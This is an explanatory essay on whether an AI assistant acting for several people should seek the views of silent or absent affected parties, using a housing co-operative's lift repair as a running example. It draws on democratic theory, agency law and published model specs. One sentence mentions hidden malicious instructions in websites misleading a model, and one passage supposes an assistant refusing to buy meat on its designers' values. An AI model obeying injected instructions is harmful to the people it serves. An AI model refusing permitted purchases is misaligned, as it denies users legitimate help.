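# Whose input an AI system should seek when affected parties stay silent or absent

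## What is the problem of silent and absent parties?

The problem of silent and absent parties arises when an AI system acts for or affects several people, and some of them have never told it what they want. The system's designers or operators must then decide whose views it should seek, how hard it should try to get them, and what it should do if it gets no answer. Committees and survey researchers faced the same problem long before AI systems existed. It matters for AI because developers now build assistants that schedule meetings and plan group trips, where one person often gives the instructions and the result affects others too.

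Suppose a housing co-operative of 20 households needs to replace its only lift. It asks an AI assistant to plan the work, and the assistant writes to everyone on the building's mailing list, proposing to close the lift for six weeks. Twelve households answer, with nine in favour and three against. The other eight express no preference, for very different reasons.

| Who | Why the assistant has no preference from them | Silent or absent |
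|---|---|---|
| Two households | They never saw the message | Absent |
| One resident | In hospital | Absent |
| One subtenant | Lives in a sublet flat and is not on the mailing list | Absent |
| One resident | Fears the board's chair | Silent |
| One resident | Thinks the matter not worth the time | Silent |
| One resident | Has written that the others should decide | Silent |
| One resident | Refuses to take part, in protest against the board | Silent |

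Of the 12 households that answered, nine support the closure and three oppose it. But those nine are only 45 per cent of the building's 20 households, and if the eight that didn't answer all opposed the plan, it would lose by 11 to nine. An assistant that told the board "residents support the closure" would be summarising the replies accurately but might be wrong about the residents as a whole.

### Principals, affected parties and non-users

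A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word this way in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should weigh but whose instructions it should not take. If Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent its interests.

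The principal is less obvious in the lift case. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different people, allows a team or an organisation to be a principal. On that reading, the co-operative is the only principal, and the assistant can ask it to rule on any disagreement. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats every user as a principal with their own objectives. If the co-operative is the sole principal and the chair speaks for it, the resident who fears the chair can reach the assistant only through the chair. The co-operative consists of its members, so it seems better to count each member household as a principal too. The assistant is then a multi-principal system, meaning that it acts for two or more principals whose wishes may differ.

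An affected party is anyone whose interests a decision may help or harm, whether or not the system acts on their behalf. All 20 households qualify. The subtenant, who will climb the stairs for six weeks, is an affected party but not a principal, because the co-operative member is the person who sublet the flat.

A non-user is an affected party who does not operate or address the system. The subtenant is a non-user, and so, for now, are the two households that never saw the message, even though they are principals. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats a principal as a kind of user, so it has no word for a member whom the assistant ought to serve but who has never been in touch with it.

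The last column of the table uses two more definitions. A silent party is someone the system could reach who has expressed no preference. An absent party is someone it did not reach, or who cannot answer at all. People can move from one group to the other. If the two households that missed the message got a note under the door and still said nothing, they would become silent parties. The resident in hospital counts as absent only while too ill to reply or out of reach. The resident who wrote that the others should decide is also silent, because that reply expressed no preference about the lift. Only some of the four silent residents have freely chosen to stay out, and the assistant cannot tell which ones unless they give their reasons, because it sees the same empty row for each of them.

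### How an assistant learns what people want

Instructions are the most direct source of input. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the end user's. The model gathers the candidate instructions, gives each the authority of its source, and discards any that conflict with a higher one or that a later message at the same level supersedes. All end users have the same authority. If several residents typed into a single conversation, the rule, read literally, would let the last to write displace the others. A resident who has written nothing contributes no candidate instruction.

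OpenAI also wants its models to avoid serious harm to users "or others", which gives the quiet residents some protection but no say in whether the lift closes in January or in July. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for August 18, 2026 concern teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do. None of the listed changes deals with several users in one conversation.

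Asking questions solves only part of the problem. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, though it also treats needless questions during simple tasks as a fault. This guidance applies to a principal who is already in the conversation. The assistant can question people outside the conversation only if it has a way to reach them, and they will answer only if they have the time and confidence. Nobody asks the subtenant anything. The resident who fears the chair does receive the question but has good reason not to answer, particularly if the board will read the replies.

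An assistant can also infer preferences from what people do. Much of alignment theory takes this approach, including formal models called assistance games, in which a machine must learn the preferences of the people it serves. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post by a researcher in evolutionary psychology, illustrates the method's limits with an AI that gives tactical advice to a military platoon. The AI learns from the lieutenant and sergeants who use it. The office that bought it is not there for it to learn from, and what it learns may or may not reflect the interests of the few thousand civilians who live on the battlefield. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the lift. If the assistant checked a log of lift journeys to find out who depends on the lift, it would find no recent trips by the resident in hospital, who may need the lift more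 than anyone after coming home.

One reply to the post argued that it is fine to align near-term AI systems with whoever bought them, and that the serious worry is far more powerful systems that don't need a buyer. This is a reasonable answer when the buyer is one person. In the lift case, the buyer is the co-operative, and most of the quiet residents belong to it, so following the buyer still requires knowing what those residents want.

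The remaining source is training, which happens before anyone in the building uses the assistant. Developers show people alternative answers to the same request and record which they prefer. They fit a second model that turns those judgments into a score, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Yang and colleagues point out that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically reduces everyone's preferences to a single number. That number doesn't directly reflect the preferences of people who rated nothing, and it contains no information about this lift. Training gives the assistant a general tendency to produce the kind of answers raters liked, and an answer can please the board member who asked for it while leaving out eight households.

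### The single-user assumption

The same design underlies all four routes. Chen and colleagues use the term "single-user assumption" for the practice of organising an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. It begins with the chat template, the fixed layout in which a language model receives a conversation. A template normally has one slot each for the system's instructions, the user and the assistant. When several people take part, developers usually put everyone's messages in the user slot, with a name in front of each message. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a native multi-user template, in which each person would have a separate role, but none of the interfaces they tested offered one.

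They also write down what an assistant with several principals would have to do. With one principal, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest utility $u(a)$. With $N$ users, each a principal, it faces a problem that in simplified notation reads

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{F}}\ \big[\,w_1U_1(a)+w_2U_2(a)+\dots+w_NU_N(a)\,\big]$$

Here $U_i$ measures how well an action serves user $i$, given that user's private circumstances and level of authority, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that user. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions that the rules on authority and confidentiality permit.

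The formula shows two gaps in the lift case. The resident in hospital has a weighted term in the sum, but the assistant does not know $U_i$. The subtenant has no term, because $N$ counts users and nobody has entered the subtenant as one. Asking the resident could in principle fill the first gap, but someone must notice that the subtenant has been left out before the second can be filled.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks derived from this scheme, with the weights and the rules fixed in advance. In one task, the model received conflicting requests from people of different rank and had to decide which to accept. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both accepting a wrong request and rejecting a valid one. So a model can work well with a single user slot when everybody has spoken and every message names its sender. Scheduling a meeting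 was harder, because the model had to identify whose availability was missing and ask for it. The best performer, GLM-5.3, reached a valid time in 80.1 per cent of cases. Llama-3-70B, a much weaker model, often committed to a time before asking for the missing information.

The experiment cannot show that the template caused this, because it did not include an interface with separate roles for comparison. Another language model simulated the participants, and the success rates depended on which simulator the researchers used. Everyone who had to attend was on the list from the start, so the test provides no evidence about a person in the subtenant's position.

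The review by Chen and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the broadest survey of the consequences of the single-user assumption. It is a scoping review, which maps a field without estimating the size of an effect. They searched five research databases for work from January 2022 onwards, screened 3,470 records after removing duplicates, and included 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026. Each study had to concern an assistant built on a large language model and usually organised around one user, show at least one more person becoming involved, and give evidence or reasoning that connected this to an identifiable risk.

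The researchers extracted 118 "risk instances" from the 58 studies, each a traceable case in which an assistant came to involve someone else and a risk followed. People are directly involved if they intentionally use the assistant, address it, contribute to it or act through it. They are indirectly involved if their information turns up in a user's files, if they are within range of a microphone or camera, or if they are exposed to what the assistant says or does. Of the 123 roles the researchers coded, 100 were direct and 23 indirect. The subtenant would be indirectly involved, as someone exposed to what the assistant does. Most of the indirect cases in the review concern information about people that reaches an assistant without their agreement, whereas the assistant has too little information about the subtenant, and none of it from them.

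Thirty of the 58 studies are preprints, and 24 of the 118 instances rest on argument without data from the study itself. Chen and colleagues warn against using these counts to measure how often such risks occur or how severe they are. The review also cannot establish how widespread the single-user assumption is, because it covered only assistants that already fit it. Their account of chat templates and preference training relies largely on Yang and colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

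Qian and colleagues provide some support, finding the same assumption, that a single person or organisation controls every agent involved, in two protocols that connect AI agents to the outside world. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent call on tools, and Agent-to-Agent lets one agent delegate work to others.

Companies have made only brief attempts to let consumer AI products serve more than one user at once. In November 2025 OpenAI began a pilot of group conversations in ChatGPT, to which a user could add up to 20 people, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). That is enough in principle for one person from each household in the co-operative. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes training the model to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. That skill helps with people who are talking, but the model would have had little information about a group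 member who never wrote. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, though the company still wants to make ChatGPT more collaborative.

### Consultation in design and consultation in use

Affected people can have no say at two stages. Developers may design a system without consulting them about what it is for, what it should optimise, or whom it should treat as a user. Later, the system may carry out a particular task without consulting them.

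When the developers designed the lift assistant, they had never heard of the building, so they could not have asked its 20 households anything. At best they could have asked people in similar positions, such as tenants, carers or members of other co-operatives, and used the answers to write general rules. Deciding how widely to consult is also hard. Stakeholder theory, which began in the study of organisations, commonly separates primary stakeholders, whom a firm affects directly, from secondary ones, whose relation to it is less clear. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the concern that, for a public-facing AI system, secondary stakeholders might include everyone.

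None of the AI practitioners interviewed for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) described setting a system's objectives with its intended users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said that the objective came from management or the customer's management, and only three used outside stakeholders to check whether it was worth pursuing. In the accompanying survey, 5 per cent of practitioners named any method that involves the public. Interviews and self-reports are limited evidence, but they suggest that outsiders are mostly consulted after the major decisions have been made, when the interface is what remains to discuss. Some respondents disliked this and wanted to involve people earlier.

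Consultation in use concerns particular people and a particular decision, often with a deadline. The assistant can ask the residents themselves about the six weeks in question, which no design workshop could have done. But the assistant still depends on its designers' choices. If they assumed that everyone affected by a decision is on the mailing list, the assistant may send three reminders to every address it holds and never write to the subtenant. A developer could require the assistant to ask, before it starts, who lives in the building as well as who belongs to the co-operative, but someone in the building would still have to give a complete answer.

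## Who is owed a say?

A resident of the building can claim that the assistant should consider their interests when it plans the work on the lift. They can also claim standing, which means the assistant should ask them what they want and count their answer. Most residents could claim both, but either claim can be valid without the other.

Suppose a family on the fifth floor has a baby who goes to hospital every week. Six weeks without a lift would matter a great deal to the baby, and a plan that ignored this would be a bad one. Since the baby can't give a view, the assistant can ask the parents, who know a lot about what the baby needs, though the answer will be their view rather than the baby's.

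Suppose someone abroad owns a few shares in the company that makes the lift. Owning shares normally gives them a vote at the company's general meetings, even on questions whose outcome will make no noticeable difference to them. They also have a very small interest in the co-operative's decision, since a new order might add a few pence to their dividend, but hardly anyone would conclude that the assistant should ask for their view.

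Weighing everyone's interests does not fulfil a duty to ask for their views, and people who cannot answer remain unprotected even if everyone is asked. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, count both weighing interests and asking as ways of giving people influence, but to different degrees. Requiring decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people gives those people some influence, though less than a vote would.

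### The all-affected-interests principle

Under the all-affected-interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended the principle in a much-discussed 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, and restated his argument in *Democratically Binding* (2011).

1. Every democratic decision needs a set of people entitled to take part. A vote cannot choose that set, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it.
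2. Existing membership cannot settle the matter either. If democrats had to accept whatever group they found, they could not object on democratic grounds to a community in which one person in a thousand has the vote.
3. People have reason to decide things together when their choices affect one another's interests. So those whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it.
4. "Affected" must cover every outcome the decision might have, on any agenda that someone might have set, because nobody knows the actual outcome until the decision has been made.
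5. Nearly everyone has an interest in some possible outcome of nearly every decision.

Goodin's 2007 article concludes that we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, 2015). Goodin accepts that this may be wildly impractical and asks which feasible arrangement would come closest.

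The argument depends most on its third step, which moves from the fact that decisions affect people to their entitlement to take part. Strictly, the principle enfranchises interests. Goodin gets from interests to people by assuming that people usually judge their own interests best, and where they cannot act for themselves he would have a guardian do it. Lagerspetz would not call that participation, since he thinks a representative gives people a part in a decision only if they can authorise that representative. On his view, the baby can have its interests considered but has no standing.

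The fourth step deals with a problem of timing. If only people affected by the chosen plan were entitled to a say, the assistant could not list them until it had chosen a plan, but it needs the list to choose. One plan might close the lift for six weeks, which ground-floor households would barely notice. Another might keep the lift running by day while engineers drill at night next to the ground-floor bedrooms. Including everyone whom either plan would affect solves the problem. But the co-operative could also spend the money on the roof or lend it to the co-operative next door, and each possibility brings in more people.

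Goodin argues that including unaffected people in a vote does no harm, because they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies with the example of a decision that affects 1,000 people in a vote open to a million others. In real life, he argues, many of the million would vote from prejudice, mistaken ideas of their interests or a wish to interfere, and they could outvote the 1,000.

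The argument has a problem even if the million do vote at random. When a million people each toss a fair coin to decide their vote, the gap between yes and no has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 1,000 votes. If the thousand affected people all voted the same way, they would still lose about 16 per cent of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the random votes would overturn their majority about 42 per cent of the time.

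The principle also doesn't specify whom to ask when asking everyone is impossible. Lagerspetz points out that the largest feasible group is not necessarily the next best choice, since the reasons against a world vote may be equally good reasons against a national one. An assistant that cannot consult a whole city therefore cannot use the principle to decide whether to consult the street or only the building.

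A narrower principle would be easier to use. Lagerspetz's own formulation includes only adults whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Getting to work or to hospital would presumably count as such an interest, but a neighbour's dislike of scaffolding would not.

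That shortens the list, but it does not explain why the people on it should be consulted as well as protected. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments from the principle do not make clear what is wrong with being affected by a decision without having a part in it. A baker who loses customers to a new bakery is badly affected, yet few people think the baker should have had a vote on whether it opened.

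One possible answer is that people are owed a say when a decision binds them, not merely when it affects them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct this all-subjected principle sympathetically but find that even its most credible version has problems. The subtenant could appeal to it if the co-operative's house rules bind everyone who lives there.

### Weighting a say by what is at stake

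Fung and Gray recount a further difficulty that the political scientist Robert Dahl raised in 1970. Decisions affect some people far more than others, so the principle seems to support unequal influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey embraced that implication in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that power over any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. This rule also determines who takes part, because someone with no stake gets no power. In their view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is plausible in a national election.

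A stake, in their sense, is the difference that a decision makes to someone's interests, and feeling strongly does not increase it. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$'s interests fare under option $x$. Let $f$ be an increasing, concave function, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The stake of person $i$ in the choice between $x$ and $y$ is then

$$s_i=\big|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\big|$$

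Each person's vote has the weight $s_i$. If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, $x$ beats $y$ exactly when

$$\sum_i f(I_i(x))>\sum_i f(I_i(y))$$

The total weight of the votes for $x$ minus the total weight of the votes against it equals the difference between the two sums, so the weighted vote selects the option with the greater total benefit, after giving some priority to people who are worse off.

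Suppose 15 households prefer the six-week closure of the lift, each with a stake of 1. Another five households include someone who cannot manage the stairs, and they prefer the night work, each with a stake of 4. The closure wins by 15 to 5 if votes count equally, but the night work wins by 20 to 15 if they are weighted by stake. If two of those five households never answer, the weighted vote favours the closure by 15 to 12. If five of the low-stake households stayed silent instead, the night work would still win by 20 to 10.

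Stakes measure how much a decision matters to someone, but not which option they prefer. The assistant could estimate a person's stake from the floor they live on and whether they use a wheelchair, but it would still have to ask which plan they wanted. The theory is useful when people are silent because the assistant can work out whose answer it most needs before anyone replies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not regard all abstention as a loss. When votes count equally, a minority with high stakes may win because much of a less affected majority stayed at home, and weighting votes in proportion to stakes would have produced the same result.

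They derive their rule from the more basic principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They add that, for the sake of respect and autonomy, people should represent themselves whenever possible. The baby's stake keeps its full weight, and a trustee represents it. The subtenant is a competent adult and should speak in person, even if the board could correctly guess what the subtenant would say.

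Other supporters of weighted votes disagree about the weights. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) think a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter, with no adjustment to promote social justice. They also reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Under that scheme, a resident who uses a wheelchair and is affected by almost every decision about the building would have to divide the same voting power among more decisions than a neighbour affected by fewer of them.

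Weighting people's say in proportion to their interests could favour the wealthy, since someone who owns three flats as investments has more interests in the building than someone who rents a room. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake does not determine how strong an interest is, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

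Somebody also has to estimate the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that the estimate must rest on a general theory of justice, which people disagree about. An assistant that weighted residents' answers by their stakes would apply such a theory even if no resident had agreed to it.

### Who should settle the assistant's own rules?

Someone has to choose the rules that an AI system applies to such questions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this choice the normative problem of alignment, as distinct from the technical problem of building a system that follows the rules. In what they call an epistocratic approach, the designers consult ethical theories or defer to experts, while in a democratic approach the people affected decide. Training a model on human ratings is not in itself democratic, they argue, because either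 experts or the public could choose what the ratings should reward.

Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer, so a developer cannot justify its rules simply by showing that they are correct. Advocates of a democratic approach hope that giving everyone affected a say can provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one.

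Steingrüber and Baum first examine arguments that a democratic approach would work better. People may know best what is good for them, but supporters would have to show this for AI and explain cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large groups can be more reliable than their members. If each voter has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Real voters influence one another, however, and the theorem could also support using a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, although the case for democracy started from doubt that there is one.

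Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in an argument from coercion. If an assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of eating it, the designers may be imposing their values on the user. To use this argument, defenders of a democratic approach must show that an AI system's rules can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way. Steingrüber and Baum see difficulties with every part. The user is not coerced if another assistant will buy the meat, or if the user can easily go to the shop. So it might be enough to ensure that people can choose among assistants with different rules.

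That remedy works for users, but the subtenant does not use the lift assistant, so a choice of rival assistants would not help the subtenant get upstairs. The subtenant can escape the decision only by moving out. Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally doubt that freedom to leave can replace a say, except in large anonymous groups where the decision need not reflect people's interests in any complicated way. The argument from coercion therefore seems stronger for affected non-users than for the users Steingrüber and Baum discuss.

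Democratic procedures also need justifying. Counting everyone's vote equally rests on a moral claim that some of the people affected might reasonably reject. Whatever everyone can agree on may be too limited to govern an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum ultimately favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, at least for some uses, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

Even a fully democratic approach leaves its designers with choices to make. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum (not the Kevin Baum who co-wrote the 2025 paper) distinguished three, which are standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out those views), and aggregation (how to combine them). For the lift, someone must decide whether the subtenant is on the list, whether to rely on written replies or the log of journeys, and whether to weight households equally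 or by their stakes. The designers cannot leave these choices to the AI by telling it to do what the residents want, because what the residents want as a group depends on how these choices are made.

### Loyalty to principals

A rival view starts from the relationship between an agent and the person it acts for. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of United States law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency. The agent owes third parties no such loyalty, but it must not defraud or injure them, even on the principal's orders. An estate agent selling a flat need not ask the neighbours which buyer they would prefer, but must not lie to a buyer about damp. By analogy, the lift assistant would owe the co-operative its best efforts, but would only have to avoid deceiving or harming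 the subtenant.

A good argument for this arrangement is that if an agent had to serve everyone its work affected, nobody could count on having someone on their side. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord, for example, needs an assistant that will argue for the tenant. The principal also remains responsible for deciding whom to consult, and an assistant that polled the neighbours on its own initiative would exceed its role.

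But one-sided loyalty is easiest to defend when the people on the other side can speak for themselves or have their own agents. A buyer can hire a surveyor, but the subtenant does not know there is anything to object to. Loyalty also does not settle disputes among principals. The *Restatement* requires an agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them to deal fairly and in good faith with each. If every member household is a principal, the assistant owes that duty to the members who said nothing as well as to those who replied. The law is only an analogy here, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of its users, who would bear the legal duties themselves.

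The developers' published rules come close to this view. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the document as ranking Claude's principals, with Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), then end users. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh other people's interests without taking their instructions, so outsiders have a claim to be considered but no general claim to be asked.

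OpenAI's rules also protect outsiders mainly by limiting what the model may do. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the hard rules that neither users nor developers can override are mostly prohibitions. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also treats third parties as a source of danger, warning that one could mislead a model into pursuing the wrong goal, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a website.

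Developers have good reason to stop their models from obeying strangers, since otherwise anyone could hijack an assistant by sending it a message. But an assistant can ask people questions without taking orders from them. The lift assistant could ask the subtenant which weeks would be hardest and pass the answer to the co-operative, which would still make the decision.

### The lift case under each view

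The table applies three of these views to the lift. It assumes that each member household is a principal.

| Who | Everyone possibly affected has a say | A say in proportion to stakes | Loyalty to principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two households that missed the message | Yes | Yes, according to their need for the lift | Yes |
| Resident in hospital | Yes, through a guardian if too ill | Yes, probably with a large weight | Yes |
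| Subtenant | Yes | Yes, with the weight of any resident who needs the lift as much | No, only protection from harm |
| Resident who fears the chair | Yes | Yes, and fear does not reduce the weight | Yes |
| Resident who thinks it not worth the time | Yes | Yes, perhaps with a small weight | Yes |
| Resident who left it to the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident who is protesting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
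| Baby on the fifth floor | Through a guardian | Through a trustee, with full weight | No, though the parents may speak for it |
| Shareholder abroad | In principle | Almost none | No |

If the co-operative is the sole principal, the last column changes for the members too, because they can claim a say only under the co-operative's own rules. The resident who fears the chair would then depend on the chair again.

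The democratic approach to alignment is hard to place in the table because it concerns the rules set for an assistant beforehand more than the choice of plan. It would give people in the subtenant's position a say in whether such assistants must find out who lives in a building before they start.

The views differ most over the subtenant. Under the first two, the assistant should seek an answer from the subtenant. Under loyalty to principals, it would ask the member who sublet the flat, even though that member will not be using the stairs.

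## How does silence differ from an informed choice not to take part?

Three of the four silent residents in the lift case may have made a decision that the assistant ought to respect. The fourth, who fears the chair, has never had a safe way to answer. The assistant leaves out this frightened resident if it assumes that all four have opted out, but if it assumes that they all still need persuading, it will pester someone who has already written that the others should decide.

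### Omission and commission

Democratic theorists have usually understood political silence in one of two ways, according to *Representing Silence in Politics* (Brito Vieira, 2020). Pluralists, who see democracy as a contest among organised groups, take silence as a sign of indifference or contentment. Participatory democrats take it as a sign of exclusion and want to give people more occasions to speak. Brito Vieira objects that both treat silence as a mere absence and so have little reason to ask what a particular silence means. She proposes interpreting each silence in its context, and she distinguishes two ways people come to be silent.

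Silence by omission occurs when people say nothing out of neglect or inability, or because they have come to believe that nobody will listen. Silence by commission is deliberate, because the person could speak, knows that others expect it, and chooses not to. One example is Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, which since 1917 has refused to take the seats it wins in the United Kingdom's parliament because it regards that parliament as an instrument of oppression over the Irish people. Members of parliament are elected to speak, so the party's empty seats are conspicuous, and it uses them to deny the parliament's authority.

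Whether a silence means anything depends on who expected to hear something, as the historian Theo Jung points out in *The Nature of Silence and its Democratic Possibilities*, by Brito Vieira, Jung and colleagues. A party leader who says nothing in a debate attracts attention, while a backbencher's silence on the same subject surprises nobody. If two households missed the assistant's message, nobody who knew that would expect them to reply, so the board can't infer their views on the lift from their silence.

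Brito Vieira warns that deliberate silence can stop being deliberate. Citizens who resent the choice of candidates may stay at home in protest, but if nothing changes over several elections, their protest can become resignation. Turnout looks the same in both cases. Similarly, a resident who boycotts the board this year might, five years from now, have just stopped opening its messages. An assistant that kept relying on an old record of "refuses to take part" would miss the change.

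A person can also refuse to answer a question and be unable to answer it accurately at the same time. Someone who leaves a question blank because the form offers only two genders is refusing to answer, but they also had no accurate option to choose.

In her exchange with Jung, Brito Vieira cautions against assuming that silent people had more choice than they did. Some people do abstain out of consent or protest. But surveys show that disadvantage and non-participation are closely related, and she suspects that silence by omission mostly reflects people feeling that they are worth little and resigning themselves to it. Describing their failure to act as a choice is convenient for those in charge, because nobody then has to ask what stopped them.

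### Motives for silence

In the conference draft *Meanings of Silence in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Gray (2012) sorted democratic theorists' explanations for silence into four states of mind, from most to least engaged.

- **Awareness.** People follow the issue but say nothing because little is at stake, because they already agree, or because it doesn't interest them much.
- **Ambivalence.** People feel that what they say makes no difference, and they stop noticing opportunities to say it.
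- **Aversion.** People distrust those in authority and make a point of staying away from a process they consider corrupt or humiliating.
- **Alienation.** People are so cut off from others that they can no longer put their needs into words that anyone would recognise.

Gray complained that theorists treat all four as defects to be fixed by getting people to talk. He later revised the scheme to five degrees: decision, awareness, ambivalence, aversion and disaffection. The new first degree, decision, covers people who have actively decided to be silent, and Gray regards them as the most politically engaged of the silent.

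The resident who thinks the lift isn't worth the time fits awareness, and the one who left the choice to the others fits decision. The protester belongs somewhere between decision and aversion. The frightened resident is harder to place, because the map describes attitudes and this resident may badly want to speak. The map has no place for the subtenant or the households that missed the message, because they have no attitude toward a decision they haven't heard of.

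Knowing every possible reason for silence would not tell the assistant which one applies to a given person. In an exchange with Brito Vieira and colleagues, Gray illustrates this with a story by Albert Camus in which labourers strike for better pay, lose, and return to work in silence. Their boss thinks they are sulking, but they have nothing to say because they had to accept his terms or leave. Gray concludes that an audience cannot reliably tell a freely chosen silence from a forced one, and that the risk of a self-serving interpretation grows when the audience has power over the people who are silent. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to give them a chance to explain themselves and contest how others have interpreted their silence.

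### When is it rational not to answer?

Economists and political scientists have studied the narrower question of when a person who is free to answer would do better not to. Their two main models each fit one of the silent residents fairly well.

The older one is the calculus of voting, which goes back to Anthony Downs in 1957 and to William Riker and Peter Ordeshook in 1968. In its simplest form, a person answers only if

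$$pB>C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer changes the result, $B$ is the benefit of getting the preferred result, and $C$ is the cost of answering.

Suppose the lift decision goes to a majority of those who reply, with a coin toss to settle a tie. Twelve residents have replied, and a thirteenth is deciding whether to join them without knowing what they said. This resident would pay £50 to get the plan they prefer, and values the time needed to read the documents and reply at £5. If each of the 12 was equally likely to vote either way, they will split six to six about 23 per cent of the time. The coin would have gone the resident's way in half of those cases anyway, so replying changes the result about 11 per cent of the time. Replying is therefore worth £5.64 to the resident, slightly more than the £5 of time it takes.

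Now suppose that each of the 12 was 75 per cent likely to favour the closure. The chance of a tie falls to 4 per cent, the chance of changing the result to 2 per cent, and the value of answering to about £1, so the resident stays silent. A resident who uses a wheelchair and would pay £1,000 to get their way would still answer, because the answer is worth about £20 to them. The assistant could also get the first resident to answer by summarising the plans in three lines and offering two buttons, if that cut the cost of replying to 50p. Whether a resident thinks the matter is "not worth the time" therefore depends partly on how long it takes to deal with the assistant's message.

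The model does not easily explain turnout in large electorates, where $p$ is so small that almost nobody should bother to vote. Nor does it easily explain why some people turn up and then leave part of the ballot blank. In the 1994 elections in Illinois, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. More than 960,000 people who had already gone to the polls skipped the amendment, even though it came first on the ballot.

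Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, used those figures to introduce a different explanation. They argued that a poorly informed voter may prefer to abstain and leave the choice to people who know more, even when voting takes no time, effort or money. Their example concerns a proposal whose cost is uncertain, but the argument applies easily to the lift.

1. Everyone in the building wants the night work if the drilling will be quiet, and the six-week closure if it will be loud. At least one resident is an engineer who knows which it will be. The others think there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be loud.
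2. Suppose that every uninformed resident follows the odds and votes for the closure. One such vote can affect the result only if some other people voted for the night work. Only engineers would do that, and only if the drilling will be quiet. So the vote matters only when it is wrong.
3. If every uninformed resident votes for the night work instead, each of them would do better to switch to the closure. Neither pattern is stable.
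4. Suppose that the uninformed all abstain. The engineers then decide, and they decide correctly. If there is only one engineer and a single uninformed resident votes for the closure after all, that vote changes nothing when the drilling is loud. When the drilling is quiet, it produces a tie. The building ends up with the wrong plan 5 per cent of the time, where abstaining would have brought that down to zero.

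The "curse" is that an uninformed vote tends to be decisive in just those cases where it does harm. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model also includes partisans, who want one option whatever the facts are. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that an uninformed voter without partisan leanings who is indifferent between voting for either option is strictly better off abstaining. They also find that, despite the abstention, large elections will almost always choose the winner that a fully informed electorate would have chosen. Other economists later found an error in the proof that abstaining is better and supplied a correct one.

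The theory has some experimental support. In *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, turnout and margins of victory came close to the predictions, though individuals varied. Uninformed participants abstained less when there were partisans in the electorate, and some voted for the option they favoured less, which makes sense if they were trying to cancel out the partisans' votes so that the informed voters could decide.

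The resident who wrote that the others should decide may be reasoning this way. If so, an assistant that pressed for an answer would get a guess that makes the decision worse. But the reasoning works only if the people who decide want roughly what the abstainer wants. A resident who cannot manage the stairs gains nothing by deferring to a well-informed neighbour who lives on the ground floor and mostly wants to sleep at night.

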